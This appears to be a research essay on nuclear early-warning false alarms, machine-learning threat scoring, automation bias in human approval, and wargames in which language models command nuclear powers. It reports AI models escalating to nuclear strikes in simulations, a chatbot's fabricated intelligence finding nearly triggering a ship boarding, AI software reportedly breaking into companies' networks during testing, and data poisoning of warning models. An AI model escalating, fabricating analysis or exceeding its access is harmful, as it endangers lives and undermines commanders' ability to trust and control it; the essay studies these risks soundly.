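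The 1979 failure, in which simulated data produced a warning of a Soviet attack, also had a precedent. Sagan found that on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. The operators were running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon. NORAD learned that the warning was false when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion in Tampa.

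None of the four later alarms came during a crisis as severe as the one over Cuba, though relations were very tense in 1983. This isn't surprising, because at a rate of six serious alarms every seven years, a three-week crisis would have only about a 5% chance of containing one. The good record since 1979 is therefore decent evidence that officers can catch a false warning when they have independent sensors and do not expect an attack, but weak evidence about a crisis, when officers expect an attack and leaders may accept less confirmation, perhaps only a single alarm.

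## Machine learning and deception in warning systems

Early-warning crews spend most of their time ruling out false alarms. According to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), US Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Operators dismiss nearly all of these potential events without calling a conference. But the Space Force expects the number of events to rise as it adds satellites, and it wants machine learning to sort more of them.

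### From a track to a threat score

Older warning software follows rules that programmers wrote by hand. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) notes that such programs handle predictable inputs well but are unreliable in situations their rules don't cover. A learned classifier gets its rules from examples. Engineers collect tracks that people have labelled as missiles or as something else, and describe each one by features such as speed, shape and altitude. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weight of each feature until missiles get high scores and other objects get low ones. The model then uses these weights to score new tracks.

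A score sets off an alarm only if it passes a threshold, which people have to choose. The table shows a hypothetical model that receives 6,500 harmless tracks a month. Its scores for harmless tracks and for missiles form two bell curves whose centres are five standard deviations apart.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average harmless track | False alarms per year | Missiles missed |
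|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,800 | 0.1% |
| 3 | About 105 | 2% |
| 4 | 2 or 3 | 16% |

Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, engineers need a better model or better sensors, which would move the two curves further apart.

The right threshold depends on what the alarm sets in motion. Let *s* be the probability that a track is a missile, *M* the harm from missing one and *A* the harm from a false alarm. Raising the alarm is worthwhile if

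*sM* > (1 − *s*)*A*.

If an alarm only prompts an operator to look at a screen, *A* is tiny and the threshold can be very low. An alarm that wakes the president needs a much higher threshold. Commanders may want to lower the threshold in a crisis, when missing an attack seems the greater danger, but this would produce more false alarms when leaders are most inclined to believe them.

### The measured benefit

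The best public evidence that machine learning helps comes from software that Northrop Grumman developed for the Space Force to filter out false tracks. Sodders reports that, in a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the method could cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real events. At that rate, operators would see about 240 false alarms per real event instead of 1,200.

The claim about real events is harder to judge because the announcement doesn't give the number of real tracks in the trial. If real tracks were as common as in daily operations, there were only about 83, and the true miss rate could be as high as 3.6% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If half the tracks were real, the upper limit would be below 0.01%.

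Accounts also differ on what happens to a track with a low score. Sodders describes operators seeing fewer false events. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the software would still show the operator a doubtful track, with a note that it didn't look like a real missile. Showing the track is safer, because a person can still catch the model's mistake, but it saves operators less work.

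Even a large cut in false alarms does little to help a president in peacetime judge whether an alarm is real. In the earlier example, where the chance of an attack that day was one in a million, an alarm from a single sensor was about 0.1% likely to be true. Removing 80% of the sensor's false alarms raises this to only 0.5%.

### Benefits that are still only expected

Agahi expects AI to help verify warnings by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. She also thinks it could spot unusual readings from a faulty sensor. Detecting faults would address a cause of past false alarms, but it may not need machine learning. After a faulty chip triggered false warnings in June 1980, NORAD added ordinary error checks and a display of its outgoing messages.

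AI could also help defend warning systems against hackers by flagging unusual network activity. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery* says new missile-warning software has better accuracy, more automation and advanced cyber defence, but gives no figures for any of them.

Satellite images might allow earlier detection. Saltini expects AI to identify activity before a launch, which could give a government more notice than sensors that detect a rocket motor igniting. However, a country may make the same preparations for an exercise or as a precaution, and missiles in silos and submarines need little visible preparation.

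More time to decide is the benefit that matters most to a president. In Blair's timeline, warning teams take about three minutes after the first satellite detection to report how confident they are that an attack is under way. Software that did this instantly could give the president nine or ten minutes instead of six or seven. It could not speed up confirmation from ground radars, which cannot detect the missiles until they come into view.

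In Barrett and colleagues' model, the effect would be larger for missiles from a nearby submarine. About 40% of minor alarms would remain unresolved in the 3.25 minutes available. If AI halved the average time needed to resolve an alarm, from 3.5 minutes to 1.75, the figure would fall to 16%. That would be a real gain in safety, but no public test shows that AI can halve the average time.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, points out that nobody has tested the claimed gain in decision time against alternatives such as changes in doctrine. Some participants also feared that AI could reduce decision time, because a leader who gets a finished analysis sooner may feel pressure to decide sooner. Minutes saved in assessment would help only if the procedure allowed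 the president to use them.

### Why a nuclear attack is hard to learn

Engineers have many examples of missile launches from test flights, space launches and conventional wars, but none of a large nuclear attack. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. They conclude in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* that better warning from AI would depend on synthetic data, meaning artificial records of events that have not happened. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) add in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that there have also been too few nuclear crises to train a model on.

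A model trained on simulated attacks learns what its engineers think an attack would look like. Stanislav Petrov recognised the false alarm of 1983 partly because he assumed that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. A model that learned the same assumption could dismiss a small strike meant to kill the leadership.

Conditions also change after training. Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and that engineers have to add each new foreign weapon to the training scenarios. An attacker may keep a new weapon secret until a war. Missed missiles are therefore more dangerous than the threshold table suggests. If the model has a 16% chance of missing each missile, independently of the others, the chance that it misses all ten in a salvo is about one in 100 million. But if all ten are of a type that was not in its training data, it might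 miss every one for the same reason.

Warning systems must also judge whether a launch is a threat. Agahi notes that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed for that judgement. In the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, for example, the radar detected the launch correctly, and only the context needed to interpret it was missing.

These problems make it hard to know what a score means. A weather service can count how many of the days with a 70% forecast of rain were wet. If about 70% were, its forecasts are well calibrated. Nobody can do this for a score that gives a 70% chance of nuclear attack, because every such warning so far has been false. Engineers can check the model against simulated attacks, but that only shows whether its scores fit the simulation. The rule for setting a threshold depends on *s* being a true probability, which no one can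 confirm for a nuclear attack.

Modern deep-learning models pass data through many layers of artificial neurons. Saltini warns that they can give wrong results with high confidence, as when an image model detects an object that isn't there, and that it is hard to trace how they reached a result. Making them easier to interpret currently reduces their performance somewhat. An officer with three minutes cannot investigate a strange result the way engineers can over several weeks.

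### Two sensors and one model

American early-warning systems already use rule-based AI to combine data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Adding a machine-learning model to this step could undo much of the protection that separate sensors provide.

In the earlier two-sensor example, each sensor detected 99% of attacks and gave one false alarm every 1,000 days. If their errors were independent and the chance of attack was one in a million, an alarm from both sensors was about 50% likely to be real.

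Now suppose that both sensors send their data through the same fusion model, and that a fault in this model falsely triggers both alarms once in 10,000 days. Let *c* be the daily chance of this fault, with *p*, *d* and *f* standing as before for the chances of an attack, a detection and a false alarm from one sensor. The chance that a double alarm is real is then approximately

*q* = *d*²*p* / [*d*²*p* + (*f*² + *c*)(1 − *p*)]

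= 0.00000098 / (0.00000098 + 0.000101) ≈ 1%.

The fusion model fails about a tenth as often as either sensor, yet it causes about 98% of double alarms. Improving the sensors barely reduces their number, as the next table shows.

| Sensors that all report an attack in peacetime | Chance it is real, with independent errors | Chance it is real, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 1% |
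| Two, each with 80% fewer false alarms | 96% | 1% |
| Three | 99.9% | 1% |

Officers who see three sensors agree may think the warning is almost certainly right when they have only one piece of evidence, displayed three times. They can infer little from the number of agreeing alarms unless they know which equipment and software the alarms share.

The shared fault matters less in a crisis. If the chance of attack that day has risen to one in 1,000, a double alarm is about 91% likely to be real even with the fault. But the 91% figure is only as accurate as the leader's estimate of the danger, which the sensors are supposed to check.

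Testing is unlikely to settle whether such a fault exists. To show with 95% confidence that it occurs less than once in 10,000 days, engineers would need to run the system for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without seeing it. They could replay old sensor data much faster, but the recordings contain only conditions that have already occurred.

Shaw and colleagues propose a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct models vote on each warning. This would help against faults found in only one model, but much less if all the models had learned from the same simulated attacks, since they could then make the same mistake. A direct view of each sensor's data that bypasses the fusion model, like the direct lines that exposed the false warning of June 1980, would protect officers better.

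Written reports can create the same false agreement. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical military exercise that includes a fictional missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the strike, another turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. If the exercise label is lost along the way, an officer sees three consistent documents about an event that never happened. The article doesn't claim that this has occurred, but the American military and NATO are bringing AI into exercises and planning. Simulated data already entered NORAD's live computers in 1979, without any AI.

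### AI in the intelligence behind a warning

Machine learning could influence a government's nuclear decisions even if the government kept it out of its nuclear warning system. Shanahan describes how this could happen through conventional intelligence. Suppose an analyst uses a language model to summarise reports on an enemy's missile units, and the summary wrongly describes routine maintenance as preparation for war. Another office uses the summary in a regional assessment, and a third uses that assessment to brief nuclear commanders. Shanahan warns that AI output can enter nuclear planning this way "without explicit attribution", so decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their view of the enemy.

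Such a mistake could change how officers treat a later sensor alarm. If American procedure still counts strategic intelligence as equal to a sensor, as NORAD's once did, a mistaken AI summary and a single false satellite alarm could be enough for a high-confidence warning.

The Chinese ship incident of spring 2026 shows the first part of this route in a conventional operation. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo was for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

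According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report looked like any other and commanders treated it as accurate. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had produced its contents and stopped the operation. Both articles rely on a CNN investigation that used unnamed sources. Those sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common standard for catching them.

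The incident discussed by Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* is good evidence for the mechanism Shanahan described. The report's military format hid the origin of the claim, and nobody outside the government knows which checks the report had passed before it reached commanders. A commander with six minutes, rather than the time it takes to reach a ship, might not have checked where the claim came from. Biddle argues that the incident could have led to human extinction, but this overstates the danger, because many more decisions would have had to follow an armed boarding before a nuclear war began.

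Shanahan wants intelligence staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A simple label may soon be of little use to commanders. More than 1.3 million defence personnel had used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service within five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. If most reports carry the label, commanders will learn to ignore it. A note tracing each important claim to the original intercept, image or document would be more informative.

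### False warnings, blocked orders and forged orders

The errors described so far were accidental, but an enemy can also cause them on purpose. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) gives several precedents. During the Cold War, the United States looked for ways to disrupt Soviet nuclear and conventional command through a programme called Canopy Wing. Israel reportedly used a cyber operation to disable Syrian air defences during its 2007 raid on a nuclear facility, and the United States may have manipulated data inside North Korea's missile systems.

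Hostile intruders can cause a false warning, for instance by spoofing, where they feed a sensor or communication link signals that imitate real ones. Data poisoning happens earlier and corrupts the examples from which a model learns. It can make the model raise false alarms or miss real attacks, and Su and colleagues note that the opacity of AI systems could hide the damage. Synthetic data may make poisoning harder to notice, because there is no real attack to compare the examples with.

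An enemy state has little reason to fake its own nuclear attack, since it would suffer the retaliation. A third party might want to provoke a war between two others, but Lindsay considers such a "false flag" operation unlikely. An enemy planning a real attack has more reason to hide it, or to cause so many false alarms that officers stop believing them. The experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed also worried about deepfake audio or video of people a leader trusts. The codes that protect a president's launch order don't verify an alarming message that reaches the president through an insecure channel.

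Intruders can also block real orders by jamming or disabling communications. Crews who need a code from the capital then cannot launch. But if crews hold predelegated authority, losing contact may be one of the conditions that allow them to fire, so an attacker trying to prevent retaliation could cause it.

An intruder would need both access to the network and valid codes to forge a launch order, since American crews compare the codes in an order with those in their safes. Forging an order is therefore much harder than blocking one. Lindsay rates an unauthorised launch caused by a third party as "possible", his term for scenarios that need many supporting assumptions.

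Lindsay also stresses that a covert attack on nuclear command would be difficult. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years of preparation, and a working nuclear command system should be a harder target. He wrote this in 2019, and AI has since made skilled hacking easier, which weakens his argument that few groups have the necessary skill. Biddle notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their software had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during testing. Nuclear command networks are better protected, however, and an attacker would still need detailed knowledge of unusual equipment.

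### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

Most intrusions into a rival's command network would probably be for spying. A government might even spy to reassure itself that the other side's weapons are under firm control. The victim cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack, because a spy and a saboteur use the same methods to get in. Reconnaissance can also come before sabotage, as it did with Stuxnet. Even if investigators find no destructive code, the intruder may be able to add some later through the same access.

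A leader who discovers an intrusion during a crisis may doubt that the command system will still work tomorrow, which makes acting today more attractive. By the earlier calculation about waiting, an intrusion that cuts the chance of being able to retaliate from 95% to 50% lowers the threshold for launching on a warning from 95% to 67%. On a day with a one in 100 chance of attack, a single sensor alarm is about 91% likely to be true, which would be below the leader's threshold before the discovery but above it afterwards. The intrusion may also make an attack seem more likely.

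However, a leader who knows that hackers are in the network also has a reason to doubt its warnings. Lindsay notes that damage to the command system could persuade a government to back down instead of escalating, and rates escalation over misread spying as only "possible". The leader's response probably depends on where the intruders are thought to be, because a breach of the warning system is a reason to distrust an alarm, but a breach of the links that carry orders is a reason to send orders early.

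Lindsay thinks an undiscovered intrusion is more dangerous. Suppose one country secretly gains the ability to disable its rival's nuclear command. It cannot use this as a threat, because the rival would repair the weakness once it knew. Both countries then stand firm in a crisis, the rival because it believes its deterrent works and the intruder because it believes the deterrent doesn't. They can end up at war even if both reason well from what they know. The intruder may also be wrong about how much it has disabled.

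The risk is greatest when a country with strong hackers faces one with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences. Among existing nuclear rivalries, Lindsay rates the risk highest between the United States and North Korea. North Korea's 2022 law orders an immediate nuclear strike if a hostile attack endangers its command system, but does not specify whether a cyber intrusion counts as an attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to examine how AI affects its own systems, but Pyongyang could not learn from such a review whether an intruder it had found was there to watch or to attack.

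## Whether human approval stops a wrong response

Governments usually respond to the danger of a faulty or manipulated warning by promising that a person will have to approve any use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls this principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". An approval step ensures that nuclear weapons are not launched without a person's consent, but that person may still approve a mistaken launch.

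### What an approver needs

Human approval works as a check only if the approver tends to refuse when the machine is wrong. Suppose warning software wrongly recommends retaliation once in 1,000 alerts, and an officer with separate evidence would accept only 5% of those mistakes. Wrong responses then fall to one in 20,000 alerts. An officer who sees only the software's display might accept 90% of the mistakes, which leaves about one wrong response in 1,100 alerts. A second officer at the same display adds little, because whatever misled the first will probably mislead the second.

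To stop a wrong response, an approver needs independent information, enough time to examine it, the competence to understand it and real authority to refuse. The system also needs a safe default, so that nothing irreversible happens if the approver doesn't answer.

Automation can weaken all of these even when a person still gives the final approval. Software that merges several sensors can hide the separate readings from an officer, and faster analysis can create pressure to decide faster. At a meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), one panellist argued that slow responses can calm a crisis by leaving time for diplomacy.

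Competence can fade too. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) warns that AI help may improve people's results now while weakening their ability to do the same work unaided. As for authority, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* points out that deference to AI can turn a decision-maker into an observer. An officer who overrides well-tested software can no longer blame it afterwards and has to defend the choice alone.

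Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. This is truer of displays and software than of training and rules, which commanders can change quickly. During the 2003 Iraq war, commanders changed the rules for Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, and the change contributed to a second accident.

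### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system. Safeguard was designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode, but then used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991 and came to trust it too much.

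On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules let crews fire at such missiles in self-defence. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident report, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.

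The operators also had little other information. A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) found that the electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". The Army had trained operators to trust the software. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* concludes that fast automated action alone was probably enough to cause the loss, but that other systems might have prevented it if they had worked.

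Commanders then wanted a second check before any shot, so they had crews put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. By Hawley's account, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The officer didn't know or had forgotten that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire at once. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

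The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification. People often describe the second shootdown the same way, but nobody seems to have decided to fire at that target. The standby rule appeared to provide a human check, but under it an order to get ready had the same effect as an order to shoot. An Army board still recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, a criticism Hawley considers hindsight.

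Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also let some of the crews' skills for tracking aircraft weaken. Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army had reduced training and crew experience after 1991, and it drilled operators in set procedures more than in judging unusual cases.

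Even so, Patriot did its main job well. It engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of them caused damage or deaths. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft made up 18% of its engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very small chance of misidentifying the aircraft on each flight can make a large share of the engagements wrong.

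### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing along a commercial route and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and sending a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters.

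The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, blamed stress and expectation for much of this. The crew thought an air attack was likely and interpreted what they saw to fit that belief. The ship probably picked up the military code from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and fighters used, because an operator had left the identification equipment set to that location. The captain had less than four minutes between first seeing the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. An officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, but the aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

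Aegis recorded the plane's altitude and code correctly but left people to work out what the aircraft was. Its large displays didn't show altitude, so operators had to read successive numbers on a small screen to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. The crew misread correct data rather than overruling correct advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, overstate what Aegis did when they write that it correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

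### Why neither machine nor crew should always win

Telling crews to defer to the machine would not have made the Patriot shootdowns any less likely, and the airliner would still have been lost if crews had been told to trust their own judgement. Removing Patriot from Iraq would have spared three airmen but left nine missiles with nothing to stop them.

The military's habits matter as much as the equipment. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that the Army tended to trust Patriot, while the Navy tended to trust the people who used Aegis. Neither habit prevented a disaster. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, uses the Vincennes and the 2003 shootdowns to argue that such accidents come from a disconnect between those who build military software and those who use it. The missing altitude display and the launchers that fired when made ready both fit this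 explanation.

The Vincennes is the more worrying precedent for nuclear warning. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado lacked good independent information, which better links could have supplied. The Vincennes crew had the correct data on board, but it didn't help them when they were expecting an attack, as officers in a nuclear crisis would be.

### Experiments with aircraft and AI advice

Most public experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, do not involve the military. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change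 their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. This suggests that a little familiarity makes people rely on AI more than none does. The figures measure reliance rather than error, because changing an answer is right when the advice is correct. Participants also got only 2.65 out of five aircraft right in untimed practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice.

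In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Wrong AI advice followed in the easier rounds, adjusted for background | 18.2% | 8.3% |
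| Rough rate among people whose first answer was right | 35% | 11% |

The last row estimates how often people whose first answer was right were talked into the wrong one. The published rates are lower because they include people whose first answer was already wrong and so couldn't be talked into it. The estimate divides each published rate by the group's practice score. This assumes that first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate as in practice.

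On either measure the cadets resisted bad advice much better than the civilians, though the reason is less clear. They had military training and AI courses, but they were also better at the task, all attended one selective American academy, and took the test three years after the civilians. The gap remains after statistical adjustment for practice scores and AI background, but the adjustment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of who gets into West Point.

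The adviser's description also influenced the cadets, who changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. (The paper's summary statistics put overall switching about twice as high in both groups, so the ratio between the cadets' figures is more reliable than the figures themselves.) The "well-tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the label made cadets more compliant without giving them better advice. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were true. A misleading certificate could make an officer more compliant in the same way.

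The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, but an AI system in a command centre might be wrong only once in thousands of cases. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. More accurate software could therefore make the remaining mistakes more likely to get past the approver.

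An older flight-simulator experiment tested what happens when a machine fails to raise an alarm, which the aircraft task could not do. Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 1999 that students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of events, while those with one responded to only 59% of the events it failed to announce.

At least one recent experiment involved senior officers, but it asked about their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges were shown descriptions of AI-enabled technology in an imagined war. On a scale from zero to one, their trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They also trusted AI less if it was fully autonomous. These preferences are sensible, but an officer who prefers precise AI may still fail to notice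 when it is wrong. None of these studies tested whether professional officers could catch a current AI adviser's mistakes, and none tested people who were tired and frightened.

### Rejecting a correct warning

An approver can also fail by dismissing a true alarm, and repeated false alarms make this more likely. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, so if a quarter were true, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms. If a warning system gave 1,000 false alarms for every real attack, an officer who dismissed every alarm would be right about 99.9% of the time but would miss every attack.

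False alarms don't always lead people to ignore true ones. Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied nearly 500 collision alerts at American air traffic control centres in 2009. Almost half of the alerts were false, but controllers were no more likely to ignore true alerts where false ones were common. Controllers can see the aircraft on their own radar screens, so they don't have to judge an alert only by how often earlier ones were false. Independent information therefore guards against dismissing true warnings as well as accepting false ones.

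The West Point paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this is probably weak evidence that rejection is the bigger problem. The totals match all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant. The figure therefore appears to count people who gave the right answer and kept it, which makes it a poor measure of how often anyone refused good advice.

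Organisations can also overcorrect. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that procedure, and that it was lucky there were no more to shoot at. He still thinks near-autonomous operation is right against a large missile salvo, which could overwhelm human operators.

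Patriot crews and presidents need different defaults. If a Patriot crew wrongly holds fire, a missile may land on the people it was protecting. An American president who wrongly doubts a nuclear warning can still retaliate with submarines, whereas launching at a false alarm would start a nuclear war. A country whose forces can survive a first strike should therefore not launch if the person asked to approve it doesn't answer.

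### Whether AI advice would make a Petrov less likely

Stanislav Petrov's decision to treat the Soviet alarm of 1983 as false is the standard example of a person stopping a machine's mistake. An officer in his place today might find it harder to overrule software that has a better record and presents a persuasive written case. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, fear that leaders could stay formally in the loop while merely endorsing outputs they can neither understand nor audit. They add that people may mistake fluent text for careful reasoning.

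Petrov's account supports the worry that human approval may not stop a wrong response. He distrusted the satellite system partly because it was new, and an officer would find it harder to distrust one that had worked well for years. He also told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that he thought a colleague in his place would have raised the alarm. If he was right, an officer was unlikely to refuse even without any AI involved.

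Having the AI explain its conclusions would help if the explanation gave an officer something to check, such as the fact that only one type of sensor had detected the missiles. But Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues favours designs that push people to check the output themselves, and warns that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

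Training is more promising, given the cadets' results, although the cadets still followed about one in 12 pieces of wrong advice. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews that the system could be wrong and showed them how to question its classifications, but in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The next false nuclear alarm could easily involve events that no script has covered.

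AI might also help an officer refuse. Erskine and Miller expect rival agencies to bring a leader conflicting AI assessments, which they see as a further complication, but disagreement could also give the leader a reason to wait. And a good adviser would recognise many false alarms itself. Suppose that an officer alone would refuse half of all false alarms, but only a fifth of those that an AI adviser had endorsed, and would always refuse when the adviser called the alarm false. If the adviser catches a share *h* of false alarms, the officer refuses more of them with AI than without it when

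*h* + 0.2(1 − *h*) > 0.5,

which means that the adviser has to catch more than 37.5%.

An AI adviser could probably do that for faults and harmless rocket launches like those in its training data. For a kind of false alarm it had never seen, *h* might be close to zero, in which case the officer's chance of refusing would fall from a half to a fifth. Petrov's alarm was of that kind, because the designers of the Soviet system had not foreseen its cause.

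## How language models behave in command roles

How often an officer needs to overrule an AI adviser depends on what the adviser tends to recommend. Researchers have tested what language models recommend by putting them in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis. Fewer experiments test whether a model that can fire a weapon will do so after a superior has withheld permission. These are separate questions, because a model might recommend a nuclear strike whenever asked and still never launch one without authority.

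### The first wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in simulated games. In each game, a single model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated. In rare cases they chose violent or nuclear actions, even in games that began without a conflict.

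*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the prompt asked for a simulated discussion among the players or only for their actions, though later papers often cite the study as showing that models are more aggressive than people.

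Newer studies use much stronger models. Some let the models play against each other, some give them deadlines, and some put real countries in the decision-maker's role. These studies still find escalation, but show more clearly how much it depends on the test.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers. One country had the larger nuclear arsenal and the other the larger army. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

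Payne counts nuclear use in 95% of the games. The one exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself. The table counts 14 appearances for each model, with a game against itself counting as two, but excludes games between copies of the same model from the wins.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
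| Reached a limited nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached full-scale nuclear war | Never | Once, by choice | Twice, both by accident |

The 95% figure is probably a little too high, because two of the actions ranked above a limited nuclear strike are only threats. Payne mentions three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so as few as 17 of the 21 games may have included an actual strike.

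Under the game's scoring rules, a model had to escalate to win. On each turn, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a five-point lead won the game. A threat against cities earned its full value only if either side had already used a nuclear weapon. Payne finds it alarming that no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, but conceding usually meant losing territory, and the game gave no reward for avoiding a war.

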